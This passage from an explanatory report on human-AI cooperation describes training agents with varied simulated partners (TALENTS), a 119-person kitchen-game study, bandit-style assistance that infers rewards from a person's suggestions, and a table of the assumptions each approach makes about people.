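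| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

In the last kitchen, each cook depends on the other to do their part. The researchers suspect that TALENTS did worse there because many of its generated practice partners were unhelpful, so it rarely delivered a meal and had little success to learn from. Training with varied partners can therefore leave an agent with weaker basic skills.

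In the online study, 119 people each worked in one kitchen (open, hallway or forced-coordination) and played a four-minute round with each of the three robots. Participants scored higher with TALENTS and rated it above the directly trained robot for trust and for how smoothly the team worked. TALENTS had used no human data, so this is good evidence that training with varied artificial partners can prepare a robot to work with people. According to the paper, TALENTS can adapt only to people who behave somewhat like the agents it trained with.

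### Choosing plans that suit many human strategies

The robot may not need to identify the person's strategy if one plan works for many possible strategies. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of someone who doesn't yet know whether they prefer tea or coffee. A robot that sees what they make on the first morning, and makes the same drink from then on, will be wrong half the time. A better robot first makes them a drink so that they learn what they like, and then lets them choose.

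The general version is a multi-armed bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot picks one, and only the person sees the reward.

One plan works for anyone who suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other option. The robot tries every option at scheduled times, which become rarer, and otherwise picks the option the person has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that, with any such person, the team's average loss shrinks to zero. The robot doesn't need to know how the person makes their other suggestions. However, Hadfield-Menell notes that such plans can take arbitrarily long to settle on the best option.

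The team can learn much faster if the person's suggestions reveal the rewards they have seen. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and the person suggests the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. This win-stay-lose-shift strategy is poor for someone playing alone, because they keep leaving good options after a single failure. But the robot can infer the last reward from each suggestion, so it can choose as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, such a team scored 3.5 points less than always picking the best option would have, while a near-optimal learner playing alone scored 3.2 points less.

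The robot has to read the suggestions correctly, though. Suppose one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10%, and the person switches after a reward and stays after no reward. These suggestions contain as much information as those of a person who plays win-stay-lose-shift, but a robot that expects win-stay-lose-shift will mistake rewards for failures and failures for rewards, and settle on the 10% option.

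Chan and colleagues also trained robots for particular human strategies and tested them with other strategies. The table shows how many points each robot added or lost over 50 rounds, compared with the simulated person playing alone.

| What the person does | Robot expects "best so far" | Robot expects win-stay-lose-shift | Robot expects an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usually picks the best so far | 2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
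| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be very good | 1.76 | −1.19 | 1.28 |
| Learns near-optimally | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |

The expert in the last column already knows the best option and makes only random mistakes. The robot that expected an expert made four of the five learners worse off. The robot that expected "best so far" helped every learner except the near-optimal one, who had little to gain. This robot is the safest of the three for a designer who doesn't know how a person learns, although it gains much less than the specialised robot when the person uses win-stay-lose-shift.

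Misunderstandings are less harmful if the person's actions also have to get the task done. In Hadfield-Menell's simulated cooking game, a person who wants soup can signal this by preparing tomatoes first, since a sandwich doesn't need them. The person can't use an arbitrary code, because the tomatoes have to end up in the soup. When the simulated people chose informative ingredients this way, the team made the right dish more than 90% of the time on average, across robots with different models of the person.

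### What each response assumes about people

| Response | Assumption about the person | Tested with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case plan | They can only do things on the observer's list of actions | – |
| Copying their choice | They choose well enough without help | Theory only |
| Asking when candidates disagree | Their policy is a candidate, and they answer as they would act | A simulated travel agent |
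| Steering them to decision points | Their policy is in the bank, and their goal stays the same | Simulated people and researchers |
| Training with varied partners | They resemble some of the practice partners | 119 people online |
| Exploring, then following their most frequent suggestion | They most often suggest the best option so far | Theory only |
| Reading rewards from their suggestions | They use the code the robot expects | Simulated people |

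The assumption a designer can accept depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. A kitchen robot can fetch an onion and put it back if the person doesn't want it, so it can rely on a bank of policies or on practice with artificial partners. The merging car can't undo a collision or ask the other driver what they intend. It can edge towards the lane line to see how the driver reacts, but only if it keeps enough room to stop however the driver responds.
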